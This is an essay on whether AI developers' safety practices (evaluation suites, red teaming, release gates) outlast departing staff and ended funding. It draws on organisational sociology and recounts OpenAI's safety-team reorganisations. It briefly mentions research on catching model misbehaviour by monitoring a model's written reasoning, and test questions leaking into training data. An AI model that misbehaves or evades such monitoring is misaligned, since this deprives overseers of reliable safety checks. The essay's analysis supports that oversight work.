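# Whether AI Safety Practices Outlast the Staff Who Created Them

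## What it means for a safety practice to outlast the people who started it

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ people to look for ways those models could do harm and to reduce the danger. Small groups of researchers started much of this work recently, often before it was anyone's formal job, and many of them have since moved to other companies, to government or out of the field. A safety practice is a repeated activity of this kind, such as a test that staff run before each release. Whether such practices continue after their founders leave, or after outside funding ends, is partly a question about AI developers and partly an older question about organisations in general, which sociologists had debated for decades before the first AI safety team existed.

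### What there is to survive

A safety team is a group of employees whose main job is to study or reduce the harm that the company's AI systems could do. Some teams do long-range research, while others test models in the last weeks before release or watch for abuse afterwards. A team has a head, a budget and a place on the organisation chart, and management can dissolve it, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team in 2024. The safety function is all of an organisation's safety work of one kind, whether or not a safety team does it.

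An evaluation suite is a set of tests, with scoring rules, that staff maintain and run on successive models. One test might consist of several hundred questions about dangerous chemistry. Another might put the model into a simulated computer network and record how far it gets in breaking into the other machines. Somebody has to keep repairing the suite, because questions leak into training data and the software that runs the tests breaks.

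In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the faults. The name comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. A test suite gives every model the same problems, but a red teamer improvises, so the results depend a lot on that person's skill and experience.

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. It gives outsiders some evidence that the tests took place, but much weaker evidence that anybody changed a plan because of the results.

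A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. Under a typical rule, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its protections before going further. Such rules often create a release gate, a point the model cannot pass until staff meet a stated safety condition or someone with authority formally waives it.

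### One test, three questions

Ines, a hypothetical researcher at an AI developer, worries that a model might help somebody sabotage a water-treatment plant. She writes 300 requests for such help, ranging from vague to expert. Under her scoring rule, two engineers who know plant control systems read each answer and mark whether a saboteur could use it. She runs the test on every new model. If the engineers mark more than 3 percent of the answers as usable, the developer does not release the model until staff have fixed the fault or a vice-president has signed a waiver. After two years and five models, Ines leaves the company.

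People who ask whether her work survived may be asking about her team, the activity, or its effect on decisions. The team survives if the group still exists, with a head and a budget. The activity survives if somebody still puts the 300 requests, or better ones, to each new model. The effect survives if a bad score would still hold up a release. Some of these can survive without the others.

- The team stays, the test runs and a bad score still stops a release. Most people who talk of a practice lasting have this in mind.
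- The team stays and the test runs, but the release meeting no longer waits for the score. From outside nothing has changed, and the system card still has its paragraph on water plants.
- The team stays and the test lapses. Nobody decided to stop it. Ines's colleagues had other work, possibly more useful work, and nobody booked the two engineers for the sixth model.
- Management dissolves the team, and the group that runs ordinary software checks takes over the test, threshold and all. A newspaper would report the loss of a safety team, yet the practice has come through intact.
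- Management dissolves the team, and the test goes on as an automated job whose output lands in a folder that nobody opens.
- The team and the test both go.

A test that is no longer run can still influence decisions. For example, a manager might cite Ines's last score in favour of a model two generations newer than the one it measured.

A new practice can spread within a company without much effect on its products. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines the spread of practices separately from their influence on products, using interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had often succeeded in spreading practices, by building formal release processes, documentation and reusable tools, but they changed product direction far less reliably. They had no authority over the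 product, found speculative harms hard to convey, and depended on the support of senior leaders. Talk of regulation or product quality did move product teams, but this left little room for concerns that fitted neither. These are the practitioners' own accounts, and a product manager might remember the same episodes differently. Still, the study is a good reason not to infer influence from the existence of a process.

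### What has to change when the founder goes

In research on organisations, a routine is a recognisable pattern of action that several people carry out together and repeat, so the test was hardly a routine while Ines ran it alone. Routinisation is when an activity becomes a regular part of an organisation's work. Institutionalisation goes further, in that people take the practice for granted and the organisation funds and enforces it whoever holds the posts. A carrier is anything that keeps a practice in place when a given person leaves, which can include colleagues, documents, software, budgets, rules and laws.

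The classic account of routinisation comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (published in English in 1947) describes charismatic authority, such as that of prophets and war leaders, which rests on followers' belief in one person's exceptional qualities. In its pure form, the leader's staff have no fixed posts, salaries, careers or general rules. The leader calls them to serve, and they live on gifts or booty. Weber thought this could not last, and wrote that pure charismatic authority exists "only in the process of originating". The followers want the community to continue and the staff want a secure living, and both wishes become pressing when the leader disappears and somebody has to take over.

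Weber listed six ways of settling the succession, and two of them bear closely on Ines. In one, the leader names a successor whom the followers accept. In the other, which Weber called the charisma of office, the community comes to treat the special quality as belonging to the position and passing from one holder to the next by a recognised procedure. One of his examples is the power to absolve mortal sins, which first belonged to martyrs and ascetics because of who they were, and later to anyone who held the office of bishop or priest.

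Early safety work at a start-up can look a little like what Weber called charismatic authority, though he warned that his types seldom occur in pure form. Engineers delay a launch because Ines asked them to and they trust her. If she simply names a colleague, Tomas, as her successor, some of that trust will pass to him, but the same problem will return when he leaves. Weber's account suggests that the test is more likely to last if the power to hold a release belongs to a post, with a job description and a salary, that someone must fill. It also suggests a more mundane condition, because in what Weber called legal authority, where people obey impersonal rules, officials do not own the tools of their work. A test whose code sits in Ines's private folder does not meet this condition, however highly her colleagues regard it.

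Weber also thought that finding a successor leaves the harder task of adapting the whole staff and its way of working to everyday conditions. He expected conflict between the holders of the new offices and those whose claims to authority rest on personal standing. Ines's replacement should therefore be ready for engineers who won't wait for her as they would have for Ines.

Writing the test into company procedure may not be enough to make it last. *Institutional Analyses of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1994) divides institutionalisation into stages. In the first, habitualisation, an organisation works out a response to a particular problem and formalises it in its policies, so a written procedure is still at the beginning. At this stage, few other organisations have anything similar, those that do have it in different forms, and outsiders barely know that it exists. Tolbert and Zucker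 give departments of poultry science as one example, and write that such structures sometimes last only as long as the person in the post. Ines's test, at the end of its second year, could likewise last only as long as the person running it, even if it has a page in the handbook.

### Why people keep a practice they could drop

The next stage in Tolbert and Zucker's scheme is objectification, in which decision-makers in many organisations come to agree that a structure is worth having, partly by watching what competitors do. Often, people with a stake in the structure also champion it. They have to define a general problem that a whole class of organisations shares and argue, with evidence, that this structure solves it. Ines's test would reach this stage if several developers ran something like it and somebody had argued persuasively that any company with a sufficiently capable model needs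 one. A new manager who had never met Ines would then have his own reason to keep the test. He could also lose interest when the fashion changed, which is how many structures at this stage end, according to Tolbert and Zucker.

In the last stage, sedimentation, the structure has spread to nearly every organisation that might adopt it and has survived across generations of members. Newcomers do not know where it came from and take it for granted. Tolbert and Zucker's examples are tenure at universities, the office memo and the drinks service on aeroplanes.

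Tolbert and Zucker expect full institutionalisation to depend on low resistance from opposing groups, continued promotion by advocates, and a strong link between the structure and the results people want from it. That link is hard to show in safety work. If Ines's test works, a sabotage does not happen, and nobody can point to it. They observe that when a benefit is distant and hard to demonstrate, organisations tend to abandon an old arrangement for a promising new one, at least if switching is easy. Under their theory, a safety practice therefore depends heavily on advocates who keep making the case for it.

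How far this applies inside one company is uncertain. Tolbert and Zucker analyse how structures spread between organisations, and mention only in a footnote that similar processes probably operate within them, perhaps through different mechanisms. They also report a 1977 experiment by Zucker with small groups, in which people passed on an action more readily, kept it up longer and resisted changing it more when it seemed to exist independently of any one person. That fits the case of Ines's test, although the groups in the experiment did not face budget rounds.

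The American sociologist Philip Selznick looked for the source of attachment inside the organisation. AcaWiki's *Leadership in administration*, an online summary of his 1957 book, quotes his definition of institutionalising something, which is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". He judged this by whether members would discard a structure once it became less efficient. If a supplier offered Ines's old company a cheaper test that covered much the same ground, her colleagues might switch without a second thought, which would show that her test was just a tool. But they might object because reading those 300 answers had become part of what they thought a careful developer does. Her test would then be an institution in Selznick's sense, and it would probably survive her leaving.

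Safety staff may highly value a test that the people who approve releases are indifferent to. The chapter *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* reads Selznick as saying that every organisation both pursues economic goals and embodies values, that the two are in continual tension, and that leaders must uphold both. On that reading, losing a sympathetic vice-president could harm the test more than losing its author.

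### A test that runs and changes nothing

None of this shows whether anyone acts on the score. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure from its day-to-day work. The formal structure consists of departments, positions and programmes, and the goals and policies that connect them. Organisations adopt much of it, they argue, because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as proper, and an organisation without it looks negligent. Adopting it brings legitimacy, and therefore resources, whether or not the structure does what people suppose. But following every such rule in earnest would interfere with efficient work. Organisations therefore allow a gap between what is on paper and what people do, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and managers rely on good faith where they could have inspected the work.

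Meyer and Rowan use safety as one of their own examples. Once the public cares about safety, they write, organisations need safety rules and safety departments, and a No Smoking sign guards against a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. They make a similar point about economic forecasts, which may go unread or disbelieved but still reassure investors beforehand and, after a failure, let managers show that they followed prudent procedure. A pre-release test could serve the same purpose. Meyer and Rowan also expected looser links between formal structure and actual work where output is hard to appraise, such as in research and development units. If they are right, Ines's test will stay in the system card but matter less and less in the release meeting.

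Tolbert and Zucker see a contradiction here. If an institutionalised structure is one that people take for granted as effective and necessary, then a structure that doesn't affect what they do isn't institutionalised. They also ask how a symbol can keep its value when everyone knows it is empty, and they point out that nobody had shown that such symbols take few resources. The dispute is partly about the word "institutionalised", but the two views also lead to different predictions. On Meyer and Rowan's view, a test that affects no decisions can last as long as outsiders approve of it. On Tolbert and Zucker's, staff who know that the score doesn't matter will eventually stop producing it properly.

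In their interviews, Ahlawat and colleagues found established practices that had weak effects on products, which gives Meyer and Rowan some support. But the study did not follow practices over the years, so it cannot settle the disagreement, which is about how long such practices last.

### Losing people and losing money

Staff turnover and the end of outside funding often happen together, but they cause different losses. When Ines leaves, the company loses whatever she never wrote down, such as why she threw out forty of her original requests. It also loses her relationships, which matter a lot in a job where, as Ahlawat and colleagues found, people get things done through informal contacts. The salary for her post usually remains, so the company can hire someone else. The harm also depends on attrition, the share of a group's staff who leave in a given period. A team of twenty that loses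 Ines is far better off than a team of four that loses her and two others.

Suppose instead that Ines stays, but a charitable foundation has been paying the two engineers who read the answers. When the grant ends, everyone still knows how to run the test, but nobody can pay for it. Weber held that charismatic movements typically depend on voluntary gifts, including support from foundations, and that gifts cannot cover the costs of permanent, routine administration. To last, a movement needs a regular source of income. For Ines's test, that would mean getting the engineers' fees into the company's own budget before the grant runs out. Weber's claim is probably too broad if it covers a foundation with an endowment and a long commitment, since gifts are a weak source of funding largely because they are irregular.

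Losing staff and losing funding can each cause the other. Staff on a grant leave when it ends, and a well-known founder who leaves may take the donor along. When a practice collapses after both losses, it is hard to tell which one caused the collapse. Tolbert and Zucker assume that creating a structure takes more resources than maintaining one, which matters in both cases. A running test has some protection because continuing it takes fewer resources than inventing a substitute. Restoring a lapsed test takes more resources than keeping it running, because much of it has to be built again.

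### When a practice ought to end

A safety practice persists if the activity continues, whether or not it is effective at reducing harm. If a bad test still governs releases, its influence does harm.

Suppose that, five years on, Ines's 300 requests have found their way into the training data and every model refuses them all. The danger has moved to systems that operate software directly, which a set of written requests does not measure. The score is always zero, and it still appears in every system card. If Meyer and Rowan are right, this test is very likely to survive, because it costs little to run, looks responsible and never delays anything. The version from Ines's day sometimes stopped a launch, which turned people against it, and Tolbert and Zucker list organised opposition from people whom a structure harms among the forces that keep it from becoming established. A test's long life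 may therefore be a sign that it no longer obstructs anyone. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a similar worry in research on corporate privacy work, where companies kept extensive documentation and careful procedures but protected consumers weakly.

It can be good for a practice to end. Tolbert and Zucker cite a study by Rowan of California school districts, in which the post of school health officer declined after vaccines arrived. If the vaccines had removed much of the need for the officers, there would have been little reason to keep them just for continuity. Improving a practice may also require stopping the old version. To test whether a model can take over a simulated water plant, the company may need the same two engineers who are still reading answers to the old requests. The attachment that Selznick described then works against safety, because the loyalty that protected the old test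 from a budget cut also keeps it from being replaced.

The company has most reason to preserve the safety function, which is that someone competent checks whether a model would help a saboteur and that a bad result can stop a release. The particular tests can change as long as this continues. When a manager deliberately retires a test, they record why and name what will replace it, whereas a test lapses when nobody schedules the engineers to run it.

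## How practices pass from departing staff to newcomers

Suppose Ines has left and Tomas has to run the water-plant test on the company's sixth model. He has her 300 requests, a four-page scoring guide, the records of five earlier runs and the same two engineers, which is more than most successors get. He could still easily end up running a different test without knowing it.

In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that an organisation stores most of its working knowledge in its routines, and that its members maintain that knowledge mainly by using it. Each member knows how to do certain things and which messages or events call for them, so one person's knowledge is of limited use without the others'. Written records can hold only part of this knowledge. Nelson and Winter also noted that if the only employee who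 knows how to do something leaves without warning, the routine breaks off.

Levitt and March (1988) emphasize routines, whereas other writers had dealt mainly with what individual members learn. In their account, routines change as people interpret past results against their targets. People can easily disagree about what a safety test's results mean. If five models in a row have passed, one manager may conclude that the test is working and another that it wastes two engineers' time.

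### What Tomas can learn, and from whom

In a 2003 article on organisational routines, Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished the routine as people describe it (its "ostensive" aspect) from the routine as particular people perform it on a particular day (its "performative" aspect). People consult their general idea of the routine when deciding what to do, and what they do gradually changes that idea. A written procedure is separate from both aspects and can lag behind both.

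Nobody wrote down that one of the two engineers calls a friend at a water company whenever an answer mentions equipment she doesn't know, or that Ines counted an answer as usable when the two engineers disagreed about it.

The documents give Tomas the requests, the 3 percent threshold and the basic scoring rule, but he can follow them faithfully and still get a different score. If he counts split decisions as harmless, the sixth model may look safer than the fifth without having improved.

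The engineers can supply some of what is missing if he asks or if they notice him doing something differently. But they know only the part of the work they saw. They never sat in the release meeting, so they can't tell him how Ines persuaded a vice-president to wait ten days for a second reading.

Tomas has to learn the rest by running the test. After several hundred answers he will probably recognise a dangerous one about as well as Ines did. But he can practise holding up a release only if a model gets near the threshold. If none does in his first two years, he will have run the test four or five times without ever holding one up. He will then teach his successor to put the score in a report and move on, and the release gate could disappear without anybody deciding to remove it.

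Small losses like these can add up in one direction. Dallinger's *Transmitting functions*, a documentation page for software that runs behavioural experiments, describes a 2007 study by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky. Participants learned how one quantity varied with another and then took a test, and their answers became the training examples for the next person. Along the chain, the relationship reverted to what learners had believed beforehand. If new engineers arrive thinking that models rarely help saboteurs, a scoring standard that each teaches the next from memory could drift toward that belief. Tomas can guard against this by keeping the answers that Ines's engineers marked, with their marks, and having every newcomer score the same set. Newcomers would then have an original to go back to, which the study's participants lacked.

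Practices can improve as they pass from one person to the next. In *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, Caldwell and Millen put adults into groups where newcomers could learn, without any formal demonstration, from several earlier members who had once been learners themselves. They found that learning accumulated over the generations. A newcomer who can watch three colleagues score answers has more to compare and improve on than one who gets a single handover meeting.

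### Laboratory groups whose members change one at a time

Psychologists have studied this process by starting a tradition in a small group and then replacing the members. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published the pioneering experiment in 1961. They used the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging the light without interference estimated on average that it moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell started with groups of two to four people, including one to three collaborators who posed as ordinary participants and called out 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgments, or generation, one member left and was replaced by a newcomer who knew nothing of the plan.

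*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976) reports that the judgments fell sharply towards the natural figure in every version of the experiment. The number of plants made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that their strongest condition might create a tradition that would persist without visible weakening. The exaggeration still lasted for several generations after the plants had gone. Jacobs and Campbell explained the decline by saying that each newcomer judged the movement to be somewhat smaller than the people they had learned from did.

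MacNeil and Sherif thought this tradition was unlikely to last from the start, because it was far from what people saw for themselves and its one-inch range allowed almost no variation between individuals. They ran their own version with groups of four male high-school students who were strangers. Each student called out 30 judgments per generation. Groups without plants settled on a natural range of 2 to 8 inches. In the others, three plants gave judgments of either 9 to 15 inches or 15 to 21 inches. The plants left one by one, and eight generations followed without them. The table gives the share of judgments that still fell within the range the plants had taught.

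| Generation after the last plant left | Groups taught 9 to 15 inches | Groups taught 15 to 21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 63% |
| Second | 83% | 28% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Sixth | 37% | 1% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

Because one member left each time, nobody in the fourth of these generations had ever sat with a plant. Almost three-quarters of the judgments in the moderate groups still followed the plants' norm, but in the extreme groups the norm had almost disappeared. By the eighth generation the average judgments were 7.3 and 6.5 inches, still above the 4.6 inches of the groups that never had plants, though the differences were no longer statistically significant. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition, so the general pattern deserves more trust than any single percentage.

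In the experiment, an arbitrary norm is one that differs from what the present members would settle on if left to themselves. Ines's 3 percent threshold is arbitrary in this sense if new staff, starting from nothing, would choose 10 percent. It might seem less arbitrary to them if somebody explained how she arrived at it. The experiment did not test this, because the plants never gave reasons, but the possibility is a good argument for writing the reasons down along with the rule.

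How much work a tradition takes also affects whether it lasts. In a 1971 experiment by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan, which MacNeil and Sherif describe, groups of three men tried to reach a target sum by each naming a number from 0 to 10 without communicating. At least 25 procedures would work, and the experimenters assigned each group either an easy one or a complicated one. Newcomers then replaced the members one at a time, over 11 generations. The groups with complicated procedures had changed to easier ones by the fourth generation. Those with easy procedures kept them to the end, although other procedures were just as easy.

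The experimenters had told every newcomer which procedure the group used, and the complicated procedures disappeared anyway, so a handbook may not be enough to preserve a practice. Having two engineers read 300 answers each is slow, and sooner or later somebody will suggest using one engineer, a sample of 50 answers, or a language model as the marker. Some of these changes might be good, but people may adopt them because they are easier, without checking the new scores against the old ones.

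In these experiments the newcomer always joined a group whose other members already knew the tradition. MacNeil and Sherif give an example of many newcomers arriving at once. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the United States Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). The old soldiers at first taught this to the conscripts with some success, but a year into the war only a few still spoke that way. MacNeil and Sherif attribute this partly to the influx of new men, and partly to better chances of becoming an officer and the lack of any similar custom in civilian life. An AI developer that doubles its staff in a year could have the same difficulty even if nobody leaves. But MacNeil and Sherif also point out that English spelling has lasted for centuries despite being highly arbitrary. Dictionaries and schools presumably explain much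 of that, and the Army custom had no equivalent support.

Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used the same illusion to test whether a person's position affects what others learn from them. In the personal influence condition, participants judged the light alongside somebody else. In the organisational-context condition, they believed they belonged to an organisation whose personnel would change. In the office condition, the more experienced person also had a title, Light Operator. The tradition lasted best in the office condition and worst in the personal influence condition.

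A made-up title was enough to have this effect, which supports Weber's view that authority should belong to a post. But the participants had no reason to doubt the Light Operator. Engineers at an AI developer soon find out whether the head of safety testing can delay a launch, and if she can't, her title will probably have little influence on them.

These experiments differ greatly from a release test, since their traditions formed and disappeared within hours among strangers who had nothing at stake. MacNeil and Sherif call their experiment a simulation and accept that it doesn't approach the personal involvement people have in politics or religion, where attitudes can persist for generations even after they become harmful. Safety staff often care a great deal about their work, so their traditions may last longer than the students' did. But unlike the students, they also face deadlines and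 managers, which could easily make their traditions end sooner.

The comparison is probably closest for judgement calls. MacNeil and Sherif argue that people rely on one another more when what they are judging is less clear. They contrast the moving light with Solomon Asch's experiments on the lengths of lines, where participants could see the right answer and the group swayed only about 37 percent of their judgements. Whether a model broke into a simulated computer is relatively clear, like the length of a line, but it is harder to tell whether a saboteur could use a vague paragraph about valve pressure. Newcomers will therefore take their standard for that kind of judgement largely from whoever is scoring beside them.

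### How quickly organisations forget

Economists have tried to measure the loss in factories, where output provides a record. They start from the learning curve, the finding that a plant needs less labour per unit as it gains experience. The simplest version assumes that experience never fades. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in a 1990 study of American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War. They used this equation:

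K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the end of month t, counted in units of past output. K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier, and q(t) is what the yard produced during month t. λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the stock is everything the yard has ever built. If λ is 0.75, the yard loses a quarter of its stock every month and has to make up the loss with new production.

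kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, on the size of the loss. Hidalgo puts Argote and colleagues' estimate at 15 to 25 percent a month, and a later estimate by Peter Thompson, who controlled for other factors, at 3 to 6 percent. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, goes further than those figures suggest. Using new data from the National Archives, which let him allow for changes in what the yards were building, he concludes that the true rate may well be zero.

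These differences are enormous once they compound. The following table shows how much of the stock is left if production stops altogether.

| Monthly loss | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | Never |
| 3% | 83% | 69% | 23 months |
| 6% | 69% | 48% | 11 months |
| 15% | 38% | 14% | 4.3 months |
| 25% | 18% | 3% | 2.4 months |

Hidalgo writes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year at Thompson's rate. That is right for the upper figure of 6 percent, but at 3 percent the loss would take nearly two years.

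The equation also implies that in an organisation that never stops, with steady monthly output q, the stock of experience levels off at q/(1−λ), where each month's loss equals each month's gain. A team that runs a test once a month and forgets 25 percent a month can never have more than four runs' worth of experience, however long it has existed. At 3 percent, the limit is about 33 runs. The estimates for ships differ too much to apply any of them directly to a safety team, but the equation shows why a practice carried out rarely is more easily forgotten than one carried out every week.

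Ines's test ran on five models in two years, about once every five months. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* reports an experiment in which paid subjects spent four to eight hours learning tasks that included assembling and dismantling a mechanical apparatus, then repeated them up to 114 days later. The amount learned and the time elapsed together explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the speed of learning did not matter. Even the longest gap in that experiment was shorter than the usual gap between Ines's runs, so her two engineers would be somewhat out of practice every time, even if neither ever left.

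The evidence conflicts on how much organisational forgetting comes from people leaving. When Argote and colleagues added hiring and departures to their shipyard model, these did not explain the forgetting. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) found that at ambulance companies, turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skill did. One plausible reason for the difference is that the shipyards had divided the work into standard tasks, while an ambulance crew depends on what its members can do on the spot. If so, departures should harm red teaming more than automated testing.

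Gains in quality can fade too. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and finds that forgetting affected the gains. These initiatives are closer to safety testing than shipbuilding is, because they aimed to reduce faults, and a manager can easily stop paying attention to faults that have become rare.

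### Counting the founders who remain

Attrition compounds. If a safety group starts with 20 founding members and a quarter of those remaining leave each year, 15 are left after one year, about 11 after two, and about 8 after three (20 × 0.75³ ≈ 8.4). Half have left after about 2.4 years. A developer may release only a few generations of models in that time, and it should expect to hand over its main safety practices several times in a decade through ordinary turnover alone.

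In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80 percent of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. If people leave at a steady rate, yearly attrition is about 11, 12 and 18 percent. After three years, 11 of the 20 founders would remain at the 18 percent rate, and 14 at the 11 percent rate. SignalFire invests in start-ups and helps them recruit, so it benefits when its talent rankings attract attention. The figures also cover whole companies, and a safety team that has fallen out with management could lose people much faster than the company as a whole.

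Even an accurate count of the remaining founders is a poor measure of what the group still knows. Suppose each founder has a 42 percent chance of still being there after three years, as in the example. If only one founder knows something, there is a 42 percent chance that the group still has someone who knows it. That chance rises to 67 percent if two founders know it, and to 81 percent if three do. A team can therefore protect itself a good deal by having two people learn each job, even if attrition stays the same. The calculation assumes that people leave independently. Having two people learn a job gives less protection if they are friends who resign together or if both follow a respected manager to a rival.

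It also matters which founders stay. *Tradition in Organizations* proposes that scholars explain the survival of traditions by looking at their custodians' perspectives, interests and power. If eight founders remain but all have moved to product teams, they may remember the test well and have no reason to defend it. If one of them instead books the engineers and attends the release meeting, that person could do more to keep the test in use than the other seven.

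The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes how economists compared the cost of building two airliners, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011, before and after a strike at each maker. Supervisors and managers filled in for the striking assembly workers. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and then quickly returned to their usual level, and the economists concluded that an organisation forgets less if its managers know how production works. A strike is a milder disruption than a wave of resignations, because strikers come back. Still, a safety team whose manager has personally scored answers and run the test is in a better position to keep its practices than one whose manager has only read the summaries.

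### Structure as a cushion

The most direct evidence that procedure can make up for turnover comes from retail stores. In a 2008 study, Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman tracked turnover at the stores of a large American chain over 48 months. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. But the damage was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures. In stores whose managers insisted on following the procedures, which Ton and Huckman call high process conformance, higher turnover did not reduce performance.

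Managers who insist on procedure may also be better managers in other ways, so the procedures might not explain the whole effect. Rekha Rao and Linda Argote avoided this problem in a 2006 laboratory study by assigning each group its structure. Replacing members harmed performance less in groups with a clear structure of roles and procedures than in loosely organised ones. The two studies have different weaknesses but similar results, which makes the general finding fairly credible.

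Ines's test needs both a written scoring guide and someone who will notice and object when Tomas leaves out the second reader. Ton and Huckman's low-conformance stores had the same procedures as the rest of the chain, but turnover still hurt them because managers did not enforce those procedures.

But Ton and Huckman studied work in which good performance means repeating known tasks. Safety tests have to change as models change, so staff who follow last year's procedure exactly may carry out an outdated test very well. *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation* (Kavanagh, 2011) describes in detail James March's 1991 computer model of organisational learning, which shows how strict training can go wrong. Fifty simulated people start with random beliefs about 30 features of the world and gradually adopt the beliefs in a shared organisational code. The code is updated from the people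 whose beliefs are more accurate than those it contains. When people adopt the code slowly, the group ends up with more accurate beliefs, because the code can be updated from those who disagree with it before everyone agrees.

March also found that moderate turnover could improve the code. His recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but their beliefs differed from their colleagues', and those differences could help correct the code. Kavanagh suggests that the model did more to create the idea of organisational learning than to describe it, and fifty random strings of beliefs are certainly very unlike a safety team. Still, the engineers could easily apply the finding by asking Tomas, before he reads the scoring guide, to mark a batch of answers using his own judgement and explain every disagreement with them. Some of the disagreements will be his mistakes, but a few may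 reveal faults in the test that everyone else has stopped noticing.

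## What happened to safety teams at AI developers when their leaders left

Ines and Tomas are hypothetical, and outsiders never see a real AI developer in that much detail. They can usually find out who led a safety team, what management did with it, where its better-known members went, and whether the company kept publishing the same kind of work. OpenAI has the longest record because it has set up and then reorganised several named safety teams since 2023. Each time, most of the remaining staff moved to other teams and the company said the work would continue. There is good evidence that some of the tasks did continue, but almost no evidence either way about others.

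### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the team aimed to work out within four years how to do that for systems much smarter than any person.

The company also promised the team computing power, which this kind of research needs in large amounts. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's total computing power. The announcement offered only 20 percent of what the company had secured by then, spread over four years. That fixed amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI's supply grew. If the supply doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be a twentieth of the 2025 supply.

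Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time before he reached "a breaking point". He also complained that his team was struggling for computing power. Later that month, Fortune cited people who knew the team as saying that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for it. Chief executive Sam Altman replied to Leike that he was right that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

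OpenAI dissolved its long-term safety team and said that it was integrating the work more deeply with the rest of its research. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said this change had begun weeks earlier. The leaders' departures therefore may not have caused the breakup. They may have left partly because the team was breaking up, or a dispute over resources may have led to both.

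Many of the people around the project also left. Transformer looked at the contributors to a December 2023 post announcing the team's grants for outside researchers. Of the ten who were not administrators or communications staff, only three still worked at OpenAI by mid-May 2024. About nine would have remained at the 18 percent yearly attrition that SignalFire's figures imply for the whole company. The sample is tiny, and some of the ten worked outside the team, but the gap is large enough to suggest that attrition in a safety group can be far higher than the company average, as one would expect after a dispute with management.

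John Schulman, a co-founder, took over the alignment research. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, according to a list of that year's departures in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The work had lost its original leaders and their successor within about three months.

At least one strand of the team's work on supervising capable systems continued at OpenAI. The team's first paper, from December 2023, tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than they are. Bowen Baker, who co-wrote it, was later the lead author of a 2025 OpenAI paper on catching a model's misbehaviour by having another model read its written reasoning. Leike took another strand to Anthropic, where he continued to lead alignment research. Nobody is publicly known to have taken over the four-year deadline or the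 reserved computing power.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that can work autonomously and automate a wide range of human tasks. Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, left in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its members. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* quotes his parting judgement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He said he could have more impact from outside the industry and later founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

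According to Brundage's farewell post, the economic research group, which had been part of AGI Readiness, moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Some other projects were to go to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had set up the month before under Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher.

The economists are easy to trace. In September 2025, for example, Chatterji and colleagues published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. It probably helped that a senior person was responsible for their work and that it was obviously useful to the company.

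Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months. It was only partly a safety team, since its job was to help employees and the public understand OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its six or seven members elsewhere. The company called this routine reorganisation, and Achiam became "chief futurist". By August he had left the company, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

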